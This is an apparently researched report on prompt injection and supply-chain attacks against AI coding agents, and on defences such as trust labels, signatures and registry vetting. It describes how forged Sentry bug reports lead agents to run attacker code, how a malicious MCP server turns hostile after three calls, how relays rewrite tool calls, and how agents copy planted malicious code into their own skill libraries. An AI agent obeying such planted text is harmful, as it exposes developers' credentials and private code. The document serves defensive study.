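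That design was reasonable while only people read the reports. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), the original account of what Tenet calls "agentjacking", describes how the design exposes coding agents to attack. The attacker copies a company's key from its website and uses it to send Sentry a fake error report. The report includes a made-up "Resolution", formatted to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing the problem. When a developer later asks a coding agent to deal with the open Sentry issues, the agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server, follows the advice and runs the attacker's software on the developer's machine with the developer's privileges. The attacker can then reach passwords and access tokens stored there, including those for cloud services and private code.

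Tenet Security found 2,388 organisations with keys that an attacker could use, and more than 100 agents acted on its planted errors during what it describes as controlled testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and says that agents ran the code even when prompted to ignore untrusted data. The 2,388 organisations may include some that are not vulnerable, because a usable key lets an attacker deliver a fake report, but the attack works only if the organisation also has an agent that reads Sentry and can run commands.

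Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June 2026. Sentry's leadership replied the same day (Callahan, 2026, *Agentjacking*). According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry accepted that the problem was real but would not remove its cause, which it called "technically not defensible". It only added a filter for a single string from the demonstrated attack. Sentry argued that its intake accepts arbitrary reports by design, so the companies that build models and agents should provide the fix (Vaughan, 2026, *Agentjacking*). CPO Magazine adds that Sentry pointed to middleware, software placed between its service and the agent. These accounts of Sentry's position come from Tenet, which specialises in securing AI agents and concludes that only a defence running alongside the agent can catch the attack.

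Sentry is largely right that it cannot separate real reports from fake ones. GitHub can withhold a stranger's issue because every issue belongs to an account with known rights, but browser reports come from anonymous visitors. A real report may contain whatever the visitor typed just before the crash, so a fake one can match it in every respect. Replacing the public key with a secret one would not help, since anyone who opens a web page can read any secret in its code. Sentry could withhold all browser reports from agents, but those reports are the reason many customers connect an agent to Sentry.

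The filter for a single string is a weak response, however, because an attacker can get around it by rewording the report. The attack worked partly because a stranger's text looked like Sentry's own guidance, and Sentry might have done more about that. It could remove the formatting from everything in a report, or send its own advice separately from the report's text. This would make the forgery much easier for a human reader to spot. A model might benefit less, given the evidence from Ye and colleagues that a passage's style, as well as the tags around it, affects how models treat it.

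Other services besides Sentry accept reports from anyone. TechSpective (2026), which interviewed Tenet's researcher Barak Sternberg, reports that Cloudflare and Datadog also issue public keys for sending data. Callahan lists PagerDuty and Jira among the services with the same weakness.

### What a provider can decide for every customer

A provider can more safely make a filter the default when the right decision varies little between customers. Hidden instructions in an issue serve almost no legitimate purpose. Some invisible characters have ordinary uses, such as joining the parts of an emoji, but a bug report rarely loses its meaning without them. GitHub could therefore turn sanitisation on for everyone without knowing anything about their agents, and customers of its hosted server got it without doing anything. An operator acting alone would have had to learn about the trick and then write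 a filter for it.

Strangers' visible text is different because its value and danger depend on the agent. An agent that sorts bug reports and can access only one public repository should read all of it, since the agent has no private files to leak. An agent that can open the company's private repositories may be better off reading none of it. GitHub receives the same issue from the same author in both cases and, as in the 2025 attack, does not know the agent's task or what it can access elsewhere.

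Even a perfect detector of instructions would not be enough for Sentry to decide what to filter, because genuine advice on fixing an error also often includes a command to run. An agent that only counts overnight errors would treat a malicious command in a report as text, but an agent with access to a terminal may run it. Both agents send Sentry's MCP server a request for a list of issues, and that request need not include whether the agent can run commands.

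Lockdown mode avoids part of this problem because GitHub supplies the information about authors and the operator decides whether to filter by it. However, the setting applies to a whole connection, not a single task. An operator who needs both kinds of work could run two agents, one with lockdown off and a token for the public repository only, and another with lockdown on and access to the private ones. This protects the private files only if the first agent has no other way to reach them and does not pass what it reads to the second.

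A provider can also send its information about the author with the text and leave the decision to the operator's software. GitHub already sends some of this information. When Classmethod fetched the outsider's issue with lockdown off, the reply included a field for the author's association with the project, set to "NONE".

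## Labelling content by its origin

The "NONE" in GitHub's reply is a simple provenance label, a machine-readable mark of where a piece of content came from or how far to trust it. The provider attaches the label, but it has no effect until the operator's software applies a rule to it, for example by withholding every issue marked "NONE" from an agent that can open private files.

In computer security, the general method is known as information flow control. Microsoft describes a version for agents in which every piece of data carries an integrity label, which records how far to trust it, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. The labels travel with the data, and anything the agent derives from it takes the strictest labels of its sources. For example, a summary that combines a stranger's comment with a private file counts as both untrusted and private. Fixed rules then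 allow or block each flow of data, whether or not an attack has influenced the model.

### GitHub's five trust levels

GitHub uses this method in Agentic Workflows, its automated jobs in which an agent works on a repository. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, a post from the company's research group, GitHub Next, describes a filter that removes content whose trust level is below a minimum the operator sets. The level depends on who wrote the content and whether a maintainer has endorsed it, not on its wording.

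| Level | Content at this level |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Content by owners, members and collaborators; everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content by contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Content by people with no connection to the project or no history on GitHub |
| Blocked | Content by users the operator has blocked |

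GitHub Next suggests a minimum of "merged" for agents that review code, "approved" for those that update documentation and "unapproved" for those that sort incoming issues. According to GitHub's documentation, if the operator sets no minimum, public repositories default to "approved" and private ones have no filter.

GitHub counts people as contributors only if they have contributed code, so a person who has only reported bugs stays at "none". One of GitHub's example workflows lowers the minimum to "unapproved" so that its agent can see contributors' issues, but this still withholds reports from people who have never contributed code. To let an agent read everything, the operator has to set the minimum to "none", and in that case GitHub advises that someone review the agent's output before applying it.

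### How approvals and blocks change a level

Maintainers and operators can change the level of particular items. GitHub Next's post gives the order in which the filter applies these changes:

1. The author's relationship to the repository sets the starting level.
2. If the operator has listed the author as trusted, the level rises to "approved".
3. If a maintainer has attached an approval label to the item, the level rises to "approved".
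4. If a maintainer has endorsed the item with a reaction such as a thumbs-up, the level rises to "approved".
5. If a maintainer has added a disapproving reaction, the level drops to "none" or another ceiling the operator has chosen, whatever happened in steps 2 to 4.
6. If the operator has blocked the author, the agent never receives the item.

One maintainer's thumbs-down therefore outweighs any number of endorsements, and nobody can promote a blocked user's content. According to GitHub's current documentation, these priorities still apply, and there are now also refusal labels, which reduce an item to "none" even if it has an approval label. The operator must turn on reactions for them to count.

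These exceptions make the filter more flexible than lockdown mode, because a maintainer can admit one useful report without trusting everything its author writes. But someone has to read the report first, which is part of the work a triage agent is supposed to save. A maintainer may also give a thumbs-up reaction just to agree that a bug is annoying, without intending to clear the text for an agent. Authors can edit their issues after a maintainer approves them, and GitHub's published steps don't include a check for such changes.

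### The guard and the reference monitor

GitHub splits the filter into two components. The guard contains the rules specific to GitHub, such as the rule that a collaborator's comment counts as "approved". It inspects each tool call and the data in the response, then attaches sets of tags. The reference monitor compares the sets and allows, refuses or filters the response. It treats tags as arbitrary strings, so developers can add another source, such as the task tracker Jira, by writing a new guard without changing the monitor.

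Comparing tags protects the agent only if the tags are correct. The lockdown mode flaw that GitHub patched in 2026 was a similar mistake, because the server used another user's credentials to check authors. A guard with the same bug would attach the wrong tags, and the monitor would let the content through.

Every item has a set of secrecy tags, S, which record the private sources it came from, and a set of integrity tags, I, which record how far to trust it. The agent has both sets as well, and its integrity set is the minimum it requires. GitHub Next gives two rules:

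- **Reading:** the agent may read an item if S(item) ⊆ S(agent) and I(item) ⊇ I(agent).
- **Writing:** the agent may write to a destination if S(destination) ⊇ S(agent) and I(destination) ⊆ I(agent).

The reading rule requires the agent to have permission for every private source behind the item, and the item to meet the agent's minimum level of trust. The writing rule requires the destination to be allowed to hold every secret the agent might have. It also prevents an agent that accepts poorly trusted content from changing anything that requires a higher level of trust.

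Consider an agent that works on a public repository with a minimum level of "approved". Each level can be written as a set containing its own tag and the tags of the levels below it, except "none", which is the empty set ∅. "Unapproved" is {unapproved}, and "approved" is {unapproved, approved}.

Someone who has never contributed code on GitHub opens an issue, and GitHub marks the author as FIRST_TIMER. The guard assigns the issue the level "none", so I(issue) = ∅. The repository is public, so S(issue) = ∅. The secrecy condition holds because the empty set is a subset of every set. The integrity condition fails because it requires ∅ ⊇ {unapproved, approved}, which is false. The gateway removes the issue, passes the other issues to the agent, and logs the author and the reason for the removal.

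If a maintainer adds an approval label, I(issue) becomes {unapproved, approved} and the agent can read the issue. Lowering the minimum to "unapproved" instead would not let the agent read it, because ∅ does not contain {unapproved} either. That change would work if the author were marked FIRST_TIME_CONTRIBUTOR, meaning new to this repository but not to GitHub, because the issue would then start with {unapproved}.

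Rewording an issue does not change its label, so an adaptive attacker cannot search for a phrase that passes the filter and has to obtain a better label instead. That may be easy at the lower levels, since one accepted typo fix makes a stranger a contributor, and that person's later issues then pass a filter whose minimum level is "unapproved".

### Compromised maintainers and leaked secrets

The filter depends on maintainers, so it fails if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account. GitHub Next acknowledges that malicious comments from such an account would still count as "approved". The operator can block the account once the problem is discovered, but according to GitHub's documentation, the list of blocked users does not apply to commands that fetch GitHub content before the agent starts. A setup script could therefore still collect the attacker's comments. The filter also fails if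 an honest maintainer overlooks malicious text in a file and merges it, because the text then gets the highest trust level.

The other limit is that, at the time of the post, GitHub tracked secrecy labels but did not enforce them. The writing rule would have stopped the 2025 attack on GitHub's MCP server. An agent allowed to read a private repository has that repository's tag in S(agent), while a public repository has S(destination) = ∅. Since ∅ does not contain the tag, the monitor would refuse the pull request, whatever the stranger's issue contained. The rule also forbids the combination of permissions behind the GitLost attack of July 2026. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a workflow that could both read private repositories and post public comments.

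Enforcing secrecy would also block legitimate transfers of documentation from a private repository to a public one. To allow them, the operator would have to deliberately remove the secrecy tag from the chosen files, which is called declassification. For now, GitHub relies on other controls to limit leaks, including a firewall and its "safe outputs", which restrict what the agent can export.

### SAMOS and labels for whole tools

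Labelling individual items requires detailed knowledge of each data source. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University (Ntousakis, 2026), proposes a system called SAMOS that tries to avoid this by labelling tools instead. A tool's developer or an administrator marks the tool "high" or "low" for the confidentiality of what it reads, and separately for the places it writes to. Every call passes through a gateway, which tracks the session's confidentiality level and blocks calls that conflict with it.

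Ntousakis applies SAMOS to the 2025 GitHub attack. The agent first lists the issues in the public repository, which sets the session to "low". The attacker's text then leads the agent to request a file from a private repository, which is "high". The gateway refuses the request, so the agent has nothing private to leak. This check resembles the secrecy half of GitHub's reading rule with only one tag, and SAMOS enforces it.

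GitHub's server uses the same tool to read files from public and private repositories, so neither "high" nor "low" fits the tool. Ntousakis offers two solutions. Developers could split the tool in two, but the model would then have to choose the right one. Or the tool could return a confidentiality label with each result, but this would bring back much of the data labelling that SAMOS was meant to avoid.

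SAMOS also relies on hand-written labels and assumes that tools behave as labelled, so it offers little protection from a malicious provider that labels its own tools. The thesis tests SAMOS only on this attack and does not measure how often it would obstruct ordinary work. For example, SAMOS would refuse an agent that reads a public bug report and needs a private design document to fix the bug, just as it refuses the attacker.

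### Labels on results from GitHub's MCP server

GitHub's MCP server can return labels with its results. The code's documentation, *Package ifc* on pkg.go.dev, defines an integrity value, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality value, public or private. A separate service enforces the labels. The developer gokhanarkan proposed adding them to issue searches, but only for users who had turned on the server's "insiders" mode.

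These labels conflict with integrity filtering in two cases. Integrity filtering puts merged code at the highest level because a maintainer accepted it, but the server labels files in public repositories untrusted because an outsider may have written them. Integrity filtering also counts everything in a private repository as "approved", whereas the server labels all issues untrusted, including those in private repositories.

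The disagreement over merged code is about how much a review proves. A maintainer who checks that a change works may not check whether its documentation contains a sentence aimed at an agent. The server's label is the safer choice for private issues, which can also contain text copied from outsiders. An operator therefore needs to know how a provider defines "trusted" before writing a rule that depends on the word.

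A search can return issues from many repositories, and the server labels the whole result private if any of those repositories is private. According to the documentation, once the items are together in the agent's context, the agent can copy any of them anywhere. An enforcement program that relied on separate labels might release an item as public even though private text had come with it. Integrity filtering can safely check items one by one because it removes rejected items before they reach the context.

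### MCP tool annotations

MCP itself has had a standard way to label tools since March 2025. A server can attach four hints, called annotations, to a tool:

- whether it only reads;
- whether its changes can be destructive;
- whether repeating a call is safe;
- whether it deals with an open world of outside entities.

In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project says that a client should assume the worst about any missing hint. So far, clients have mainly used the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. The open-world hint is the most relevant to injection, since a client can use it to decide which tools' output to examine more closely.

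Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, which documents one of the official software kits, adds that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server. Each client has to judge which servers to trust, and according to the March post, most trust any server that someone has installed.

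Annotations can help when a tool's provider is honest, but they cannot restrain a malicious provider, which can mark a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files. Hints are dangerous when they make a client less careful. A client can safely act on an unknown server's warning that a tool is destructive or returns outside content, because the worst result is an unnecessary check.

Most tools have no annotations. For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected the definitions of 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers, which they selected by hand from popular GitHub projects. Only 325 of the tools (17.5%) used annotations. The sample excludes servers that generate their tool definitions while running. The count includes tools with any annotation, so the share with the open-world hint may be lower.

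A client that followed the cautious defaults would treat the other 1,531 tools as destructive and open to the outside world. If it asked for confirmation each time, many people would probably choose "Always Allow". According to the March post, clients differ in how strictly they follow the defaults.

### Proposed trust labels for MCP results

Tool annotations also cannot identify the author of a particular result. Under the July 2026 specification, a server can mark a result with its intended audience, priority and time of last change, but has no standard mark for trust. GitHub and OpenAI have co-written a proposal, SEP-1913, to add one. A summary on the page for Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862* (2025) lists marks for sensitive, private and malicious content, and a field for attribution. Each item in a search result could have its own marks, which would persist as the agent used the data.

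In April 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) group working on annotations still listed SEP-1913 as a draft and had not settled whether results should carry annotations at all. A provider can already put labels in MCP's general-purpose metadata field, as GitHub's server does. But a client not written to use those labels will ignore them, so this approach mainly suits organisations that control both the server and the client.

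### Chrome's label for untrusted content

Google is testing a similar label for websites in Chrome. WebMCP lets a site offer tools to an agent in the visitor's browser. Guidance from Chrome for Developers (2026), updated in September, advises sites to add untrustedContentHint to any tool that returns text from users or other outside sources. It recommends a separate hint for tools with serious consequences, such as transferring money, so that the browser or agent can ask for confirmation first.

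An online shop can easily tell that its review tool returns text written by strangers. The chatbot plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied lost that information when they scraped shops' pages. However, untrustedContentHint applies to a whole tool. If one tool returns both the shop's product description and customers' reviews, the agent cannot use the hint to tell them apart.

A companion page for agent builders by Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends using the hint to trigger spotlighting. The agent's software can put delimiters around the text or convert it to Base64, which makes it about a third longer. Both methods still depend on the model treating the marked text as data, and adaptive attacks nearly always overcame delimiters in the tests described earlier. An accurate label therefore gives much weaker protection here than in GitHub's filter, which removes the text before the model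 receives it.

Chrome's sample instruction to the model also declares all WebMCP output untrusted, with or without the hint. This default is sensible because developers may forget the hint and malicious sites will omit it. As a result, an agent using the sample instruction gains little when sites label their tools correctly.

### Signatures and what they prove

A label is useful only if it arrives unaltered, which a digital signature can establish. The sender uses a private key to compute a code from the content, and the receiver checks the code with a matching public key. If anyone has changed the content, the check fails.

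Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, tested signatures on a related problem, protecting the replies that an agent receives from its model. Some operators connect to models through a relay, an intermediary that may offer lower prices or a way around regional restrictions. The relay can read the traffic, and without a signature it can also change the model's tool calls. In the paper's attack, the relay rewrites one executable part of a reply, then has the same model rewrite the surrounding text so that the reply looks natural.

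Across five models, this tampering redirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks on a benchmark called ASB and succeeded in 72.5% of cases on AgentDojo. The researchers also had the relay insert security flaws into code. In repairs to the web framework Django, the code failed a hidden security check in 69.0% of cases, compared with 10.5% without tampering. On APPS, a set of programming problems, 99.7% of the tampered solutions that passed the public tests contained the flaw. Luo and colleagues point out that these rates are not comparable with those for prompt injection, because the relay's attack does not depend on the model following injected instructions.

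In one defence, the company that serves the model signs each tool call, and a small program beside the agent checks the signature before the agent acts. Honest relays between the company and the agent may reorder fields or change spacing, so the signature covers a standardised form of the call, including the tool's name and arguments. It also covers the request and the position in the conversation, which prevents a relay from reusing an old reply. The checking program already has the public key and a rule that replies must be signed, so it rejects any reply whose signature a relay has removed.

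In the tests, the program rejected every tampered reply and accepted all 694 genuine ones. The defence typically added about 3 milliseconds per call. The operator must get the public key by a route the relay does not control. The signature does not cover the model's ordinary prose.

Providers could sign the results of their tools in a similar way. A signature shows who sent the content and that nobody altered it afterwards, but it does not show that the content is harmless. GitHub could have validly signed the malicious issue in the 2025 attack, because its server returned exactly what the attacker had written. Sentry could sign a fake error report, and a malicious provider can sign its own instructions. DKIM, the email signing system on which Luo and colleagues modelled their defence, has the same limitation, because spammers can sign mail from domains they own.

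Signatures would be more useful for protecting labels. If GitHub signed an issue together with its author's status, the operator's software could confirm that the status "NONE" came from GitHub, even after the issue had passed through another company's gateway. The software could then ignore any claim of authorship in the issue's text. But a gateway that removed hidden characters from the issue would invalidate the signature. The gateway would have to check GitHub's signature, clean the text and sign the result itself, and the operator would have to trust the gateway's key as well as GitHub's.

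## Checking servers and skills before they are distributed

A malicious publisher can sign a server or skill too, so a registry also needs to inspect the package itself before any operator installs it.

### What a registry can inspect

*Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, 2026) presents SkillSec-Eval, a test framework whose checks a thorough registry could run on submitted skills. It first uses fixed rules to confirm that a trusted publisher signed the skill, that the version number has not gone backwards, and that the files match their recorded hash, a short code computed from their contents. It also uses fixed rules to search the code for risky functions, such as those that run other programs. A language model then reads the description, requested permissions and written instructions, and judges whether they are consistent. For example, a PDF converter that tells the agent to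 read saved passwords should fail this check.

The registry can compare each update with the previous version. SkillSec-Eval rejects updates that come from a different publisher or add software packages not on an approved list. It flags new high-risk permissions and tools for review, and it measures how much the instructions have changed.

A registry can learn little about a skill's capabilities from what the skill's author declares. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, scanned 6,309 listings on two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub. A skill's header can list the tools it uses, but only 770 of the 6,061 listings with a readable header declared any, and 59% of those 770 understated what the package could do. Half of all listings contained evidence that the skill could run shell commands, which give it broad control of the machine.

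The list of tools does not restrict the skill either. Its formal purpose is to approve those tools in advance. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that software treats the list inconsistently. Claude Code uses it when authorising tool calls, but Anthropic's kit for building agents ignores it. A registry therefore has to inspect the whole package, including scripts and supporting files.

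Even a full inspection cannot rule out data theft made possible by combining tools, because the registry has no record of what else each operator has installed.

### Tests of current vetting

Many registries have done far less than this. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes a test in which the company submitted a proof-of-concept malicious entry to eleven MCP registries, and nine accepted it. *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, the company's summary for security managers, adds that the nine accepted it without any review and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it, which leaves the result at the eleventh registry unclear.

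A test by OX Security, which sells security products, shows that getting listed was easy in most places and that at least one registry had a check that worked. The test does not measure how often attackers get entries listed or how many people install them. OX advises operators to use only official directories such as GitHub's.

In an earlier test, described in *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) wrote a weather server that called a suspicious function, whose name differed by one letter from that of a harmless function in the same file. They stated in its documentation that the server simulated malicious behaviour, then submitted it to three widely used listing sites, Smithery.ai, MCP.so and Glama. All three accepted it without a warning, and Glama labelled it safe to use.

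The suspicious function did nothing harmful, so a scanner that checked only for harmful code would have correctly passed it, but anyone who read the documentation would have had reason to stop the submission.

The researchers also tested whether users could protect themselves. They built an imitation listing site with 13 servers, four of them malicious, and recruited 20 people, most of whom worked or studied in software or AI. The participants first chose servers for a travel-planning agent, without any warning about malicious ones. Fifteen (75%) picked at least one malicious server.

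This is close to what chance would produce. Participants chose 3.15 servers on average, and someone who picks three of the 13 at random has a 71% chance of including at least one of the four malicious ones. The comparison is rough because some servers suited the task better than others, but it suggests that the listings gave people little useful warning.

The researchers then told participants that four servers were malicious and asked which ones. One person, a developer with security experience, found all four, while eight found none. On average, participants found 1.15, slightly fewer than the 1.23 expected from four random guesses. Most participants examined the source code, so access to it was not enough to identify the malicious servers.

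Users also rely on the sites' own marks of approval. At least 14 of the 20 said that star ratings, verified icons and security assurances could increase their trust and make them less careful. A wrong "safe" label can therefore do more harm than no label.

### The ClawHub audit

ClawHub is a marketplace of skills for AI agents, including the personal agent OpenClaw. In early February, Snyk (2026) scanned every skill on ClawHub and the 100 most-used skills on another site, skills.sh, 3,984 in total. At the time, an author needed only an instruction file and a GitHub account at least a week old to publish on ClawHub. ClawHub did not review skills for security or require authors to sign them.

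Snyk's scanners detected prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub's skills, and human reviewers confirmed that 76 skills (1.9%) were malicious. Eight of those were still available when Snyk published its results. The scanners flagged 534 skills (13.4%) for at least one critical problem. The headline of Snyk's post gives much higher figures, with prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads, but 1,467 (36.8%) is the number of skills with a security flaw of any kind, including careless handling of passwords.

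*Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues), Snyk's fuller account of the audit, recommends that marketplaces block any skill with a critical finding until a person has reviewed it. Submissions had reached more than 500 a day by early February. If 13.4% of them had a critical finding, reviewers would have about 67 skills to check each day, which is a lot of work for a free marketplace but far less than reviewing every submission.

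It is uncertain how many malicious skills such a system would miss. Snyk reports that its critical-level detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 popular ones. But the reviewers found the malicious skills by checking those that the scanners had flagged, so a malicious skill that every scanner missed would not count against the detection rate. The 100 popular skills are also an easy test for false alarms, because they are probably better written than most submissions.

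### Changes after approval

After a registry approves a server, its operator may later run different code. Song and colleagues found that the listing sites only linked to the servers' code on GitHub instead of hosting it. The code behind a link can change without a new submission, and anyone who takes over the linked address also takes over the listing. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) attributes many of the ways to hijack servers to the lack of a vetted submission process.

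Some common ways of starting a server make such changes hard to notice. The commands npx and uvx can download the server again each time it runs, so a malicious new version may arrive without anyone deciding to install it. Operators can specify a fixed version instead, but then they also have to install security patches deliberately.

A server can also change its behaviour without releasing a new version. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a malicious server that the security company Pillar Security found in August 2026. Its tools for formatting and summarising text worked normally for a client's first three calls. After that, the server changed its tool descriptions into instructions to search for passwords and access keys and to hide the search from the user. A registry that tried each tool once would have found nothing wrong.

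The attacker distributed the server through 23 proposed changes to other people's projects on GitHub, two of which were submissions to directories or lists. None had been merged when Pillar checked. A careful reader could have found the three-call trigger in the server's public source code. But when a server runs on its provider's own machine, the provider can publish one version of the code and run another.

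Fogel recommends that the client record a fingerprint of the tool descriptions when the operator approves a server. If the descriptions later change, the client should alert the operator and require new approval before the changed tool can influence sensitive actions. This check would have caught the Deadbugz server when it changed. It would not catch malicious text in a tool's results, because results are supposed to differ between calls.

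Skills have a similar weakness. According to Li and colleagues, the operator's approval applies to a skill's identity, not to a particular version of its content. If the author changes the instructions, the new text is still approved, so an attacker who takes over the author's account can also change them without new approval.

### Content outside the package

A hash can detect changes to a skill's files, but many skills also depend on material stored elsewhere. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill for the website moltbook.com that runs every few hours without supervision and tells the agent to download the skill's latest instructions from the site. Whoever runs the site can therefore change the instructions for all the skill's users at once.

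Suppose a skill file contains only the web address of its instructions, and a registry approves the file and records its hash. If someone later changed the instructions on the website, the agent would follow the new ones. The hash would still match and a signature on the file would remain valid, because the file itself would not have changed.

The audit found such dependence on outside code or instructions in 2.9% of ClawHub's skills and 21% of the confirmed malicious ones. A registry can detect that a skill fetches instructions from an outside address, though it cannot know what that address will return later. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise skill authors to make their skills self-contained and leave updates to the marketplace. Each change would then go through the registry, which could compare the new version with the one it had approved.

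This rule is harder to apply to skills meant to read outside material, such as one for researching products on the web. About 18% of ClawHub's skills fetched content from third parties, and banning them all would remove many useful ones. A registry can confirm that such a skill includes instructions to treat web pages with caution, but it cannot check the pages themselves, so someone has to screen them when the agent reads them.

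### Skill text as trusted instruction

A malicious skill has an advantage over a malicious web page, because the agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. Li and colleagues trace how a skill's text reaches the model. At the start of a session, the agent's software puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. When the model selects a skill for the user's request, the agent reads that skill's full instruction file, then opens any supporting files it needs.

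A skill's instructions therefore have the same authority as the system prompt, and nothing marks them as untrusted. Li and colleagues note that models differ in how they respond when these instructions conflict with the user's request.

A filter could remove every command from a bug report and still leave a useful report, but a skill needs its commands to work, so a reviewer has to decide whether each one serves the skill's stated purpose. Li and colleagues point out that the skill's description is rarely precise enough to settle this. A skill that "helps deploy websites" may legitimately need to read an access key and send it to a hosting company, and an attacker could describe a skill that steals the key in almost the same words.

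The agent's own judgement is a less useful safeguard when the package contains scripts, because the agent usually runs a script without reading its code and the model receives only the output. A registry that checks scripts can catch harmful code that the model may never see.

The description also affects which skill the agent chooses. In one SkillSec-Eval experiment, the agent chose a malicious skill with invented ratings, badges or endorsements in 68 of the 149 cases where it was among the five candidates. Openly commanding the agent to choose the malicious skill worked in only 9 of 192 cases. Using a language model to remove promotional claims from the descriptions reduced the 68 cases to 13. Badhe and colleagues did this just before the agent chose, but a registry could do much of this cleaning once for everyone.

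### False alarms in SkillSec-Eval

SkillSec-Eval also measured how many harmless skills its checks would reject. It tested submissions using 35 malicious skills, covering seven types of attack, and ten harmless ones. For updates, it used 100 malicious updates, covering five types of attack, and harmless revisions of 100 real skills, each written by a language model.

To measure how much a skill's instructions had changed, the researchers used a small model that converts text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings produce similar lists, and identical texts have a similarity of 1. The registry flags an update if the similarity between the old and new instructions falls below a chosen threshold, so a higher threshold flags more updates.

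The table applies the measured false positive rates to 1,000 harmless items.

| Check | Malicious items caught | False positive rate | Harmless items flagged per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission: fixed rules only | 47.1% | 0% | 0 |
| Submission: language model only | 57.1% | 20% | 200 |
| Submission: both | 92.1% | 20% | 200 |
| Update: threshold 0.80 | 100% | 37% | 370 |
| Update: threshold 0.75 | 100% | 12% | 120 |
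| Update: threshold 0.70 | 100% | 5% | 50 |
| Update: threshold 0.65 | 100% | 2% | 20 |

The fixed rules find missing signatures and altered files, while the language model finds instructions that do not fit the description. Together they caught far more attacks than either did alone, but a registry that used both would wrongly flag 200 of 1,000 harmless submissions.

Malicious submissions are much rarer than harmless ones, so most of the flagged skills would be harmless. If 1.9% of submissions were malicious, as in the ClawHub audit, 1,000 harmless skills would arrive with about 19 malicious ones. The combined check would catch about 18 of those and let one or two through. Reviewers would have about 218 flagged skills to read, and only one in twelve would be malicious. If the registry automatically rejected every flagged skill, a fifth of honest authors would have to rewrite their skills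 or publish elsewhere.

The 20% rate comes from two harmless skills, both poorly documented tools that asked for permission to run shell commands. They were the only harmless skills of this kind in the test set, so the rate depends on how many such skills the researchers included. It could be higher on a real marketplace, since Pandey and colleagues found that many skills can run shell commands and few declare it.

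The results for updates are based on more data, but only 20 of the 100 malicious updates had to be caught by the similarity score. Other checks, such as those for a new publisher or new permissions, caught the rest. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 cut false alarms from 37% to 5% without missing any malicious updates. However, none of the 20 scored above 0.46, so even a threshold of 0.50 would have caught them all.

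An adaptive attacker could aim for a higher score. The check measures how much the text has changed, and one harmful sentence added to a long set of instructions may change it very little. An honest author who reorganises the whole skill can get a lower score than the attacker. Badhe and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt across several stages, which they list as a limitation. They also used one family of models for both the audit and the agent that chooses skills, so the two may miss the same problems.

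Crude rules can be worse than either check. In another part of the study, a filter that searched the instructions for words such as "post", "http" and "secret" rejected 158 of 177 harmless skills. The researchers recommend analysing each skill properly once, when the registry receives it, instead of applying broad word filters every time an agent searches for a skill.

### When the agent writes the harmful skill

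All these checks can catch a harmful skill only if it passes through the registry, but some agents also write and save their own skills. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that keep a library of small programs and base new ones on existing ones. The paper calls these programs skills, although they differ from ClawHub's packages of written instructions.

The attacker adds a few malicious programs to a shared library. Each looks like an ordinary utility, but the attacker has surrounded its harmful code with elements that encourage copying, such as a comment with an instruction to preserve that part exactly. The attack works even if the agent never runs these original programs. The agent retrieves one as an example and writes a new program, under a different name, that includes the harmful code. It then runs the new program and saves it to the library, where it can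 be copied again in later tasks.

In tests of six models on 153 software tasks, the agent added a new malicious program to its library in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks, depending on the model. By the end, the libraries held 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious programs as the attacker had planted. Even without the encouragement to copy, one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, copied the harmful code in 11.1% of tasks.

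Screening the planted programs did not work well. A list of banned names missed all of them, and a code scanner's detection rate fell to 25% after the researchers rewrote one line. A classifier for injected instructions caught them, but it also flagged 47% of harmless programs.

A better scanner at the registry would help only before the agent makes its first copy, because the agent saves copies under new names directly to the operator's library without submitting them to anyone. Three of the six models kept producing malicious programs after the researchers removed the planted ones. Qwen3, the worst affected, still did so in 68% of tasks in the fifth round.

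Wu and colleagues reduced the rate to 6.7% or less by adding to the system prompt a fixed instruction that discourages this sort of copying. They describe the instruction as a soft control whose effect depends on the model. They also propose quarantining new programs until they have a valid signature. Both measures apply on the operator's side, where the agent writes the program.

### What one removal achieves

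When a registry removes a malicious server or skill, it protects everyone who would have installed it later. The registry can also remove everything from one publisher. Snyk linked more than 40 of the malicious ClawHub skills to a single account.

Stopping malicious skills quickly can prevent many installations. Li and colleagues cite a campaign of malicious skills that ran throughout July 2026 and reached more than 1.7 million installations before someone disrupted it. If the installations were spread evenly over the month, stopping the campaign one day earlier would have prevented about 55,000 of them. Some of the installations were on automated build machines, so the number of people affected was probably smaller.

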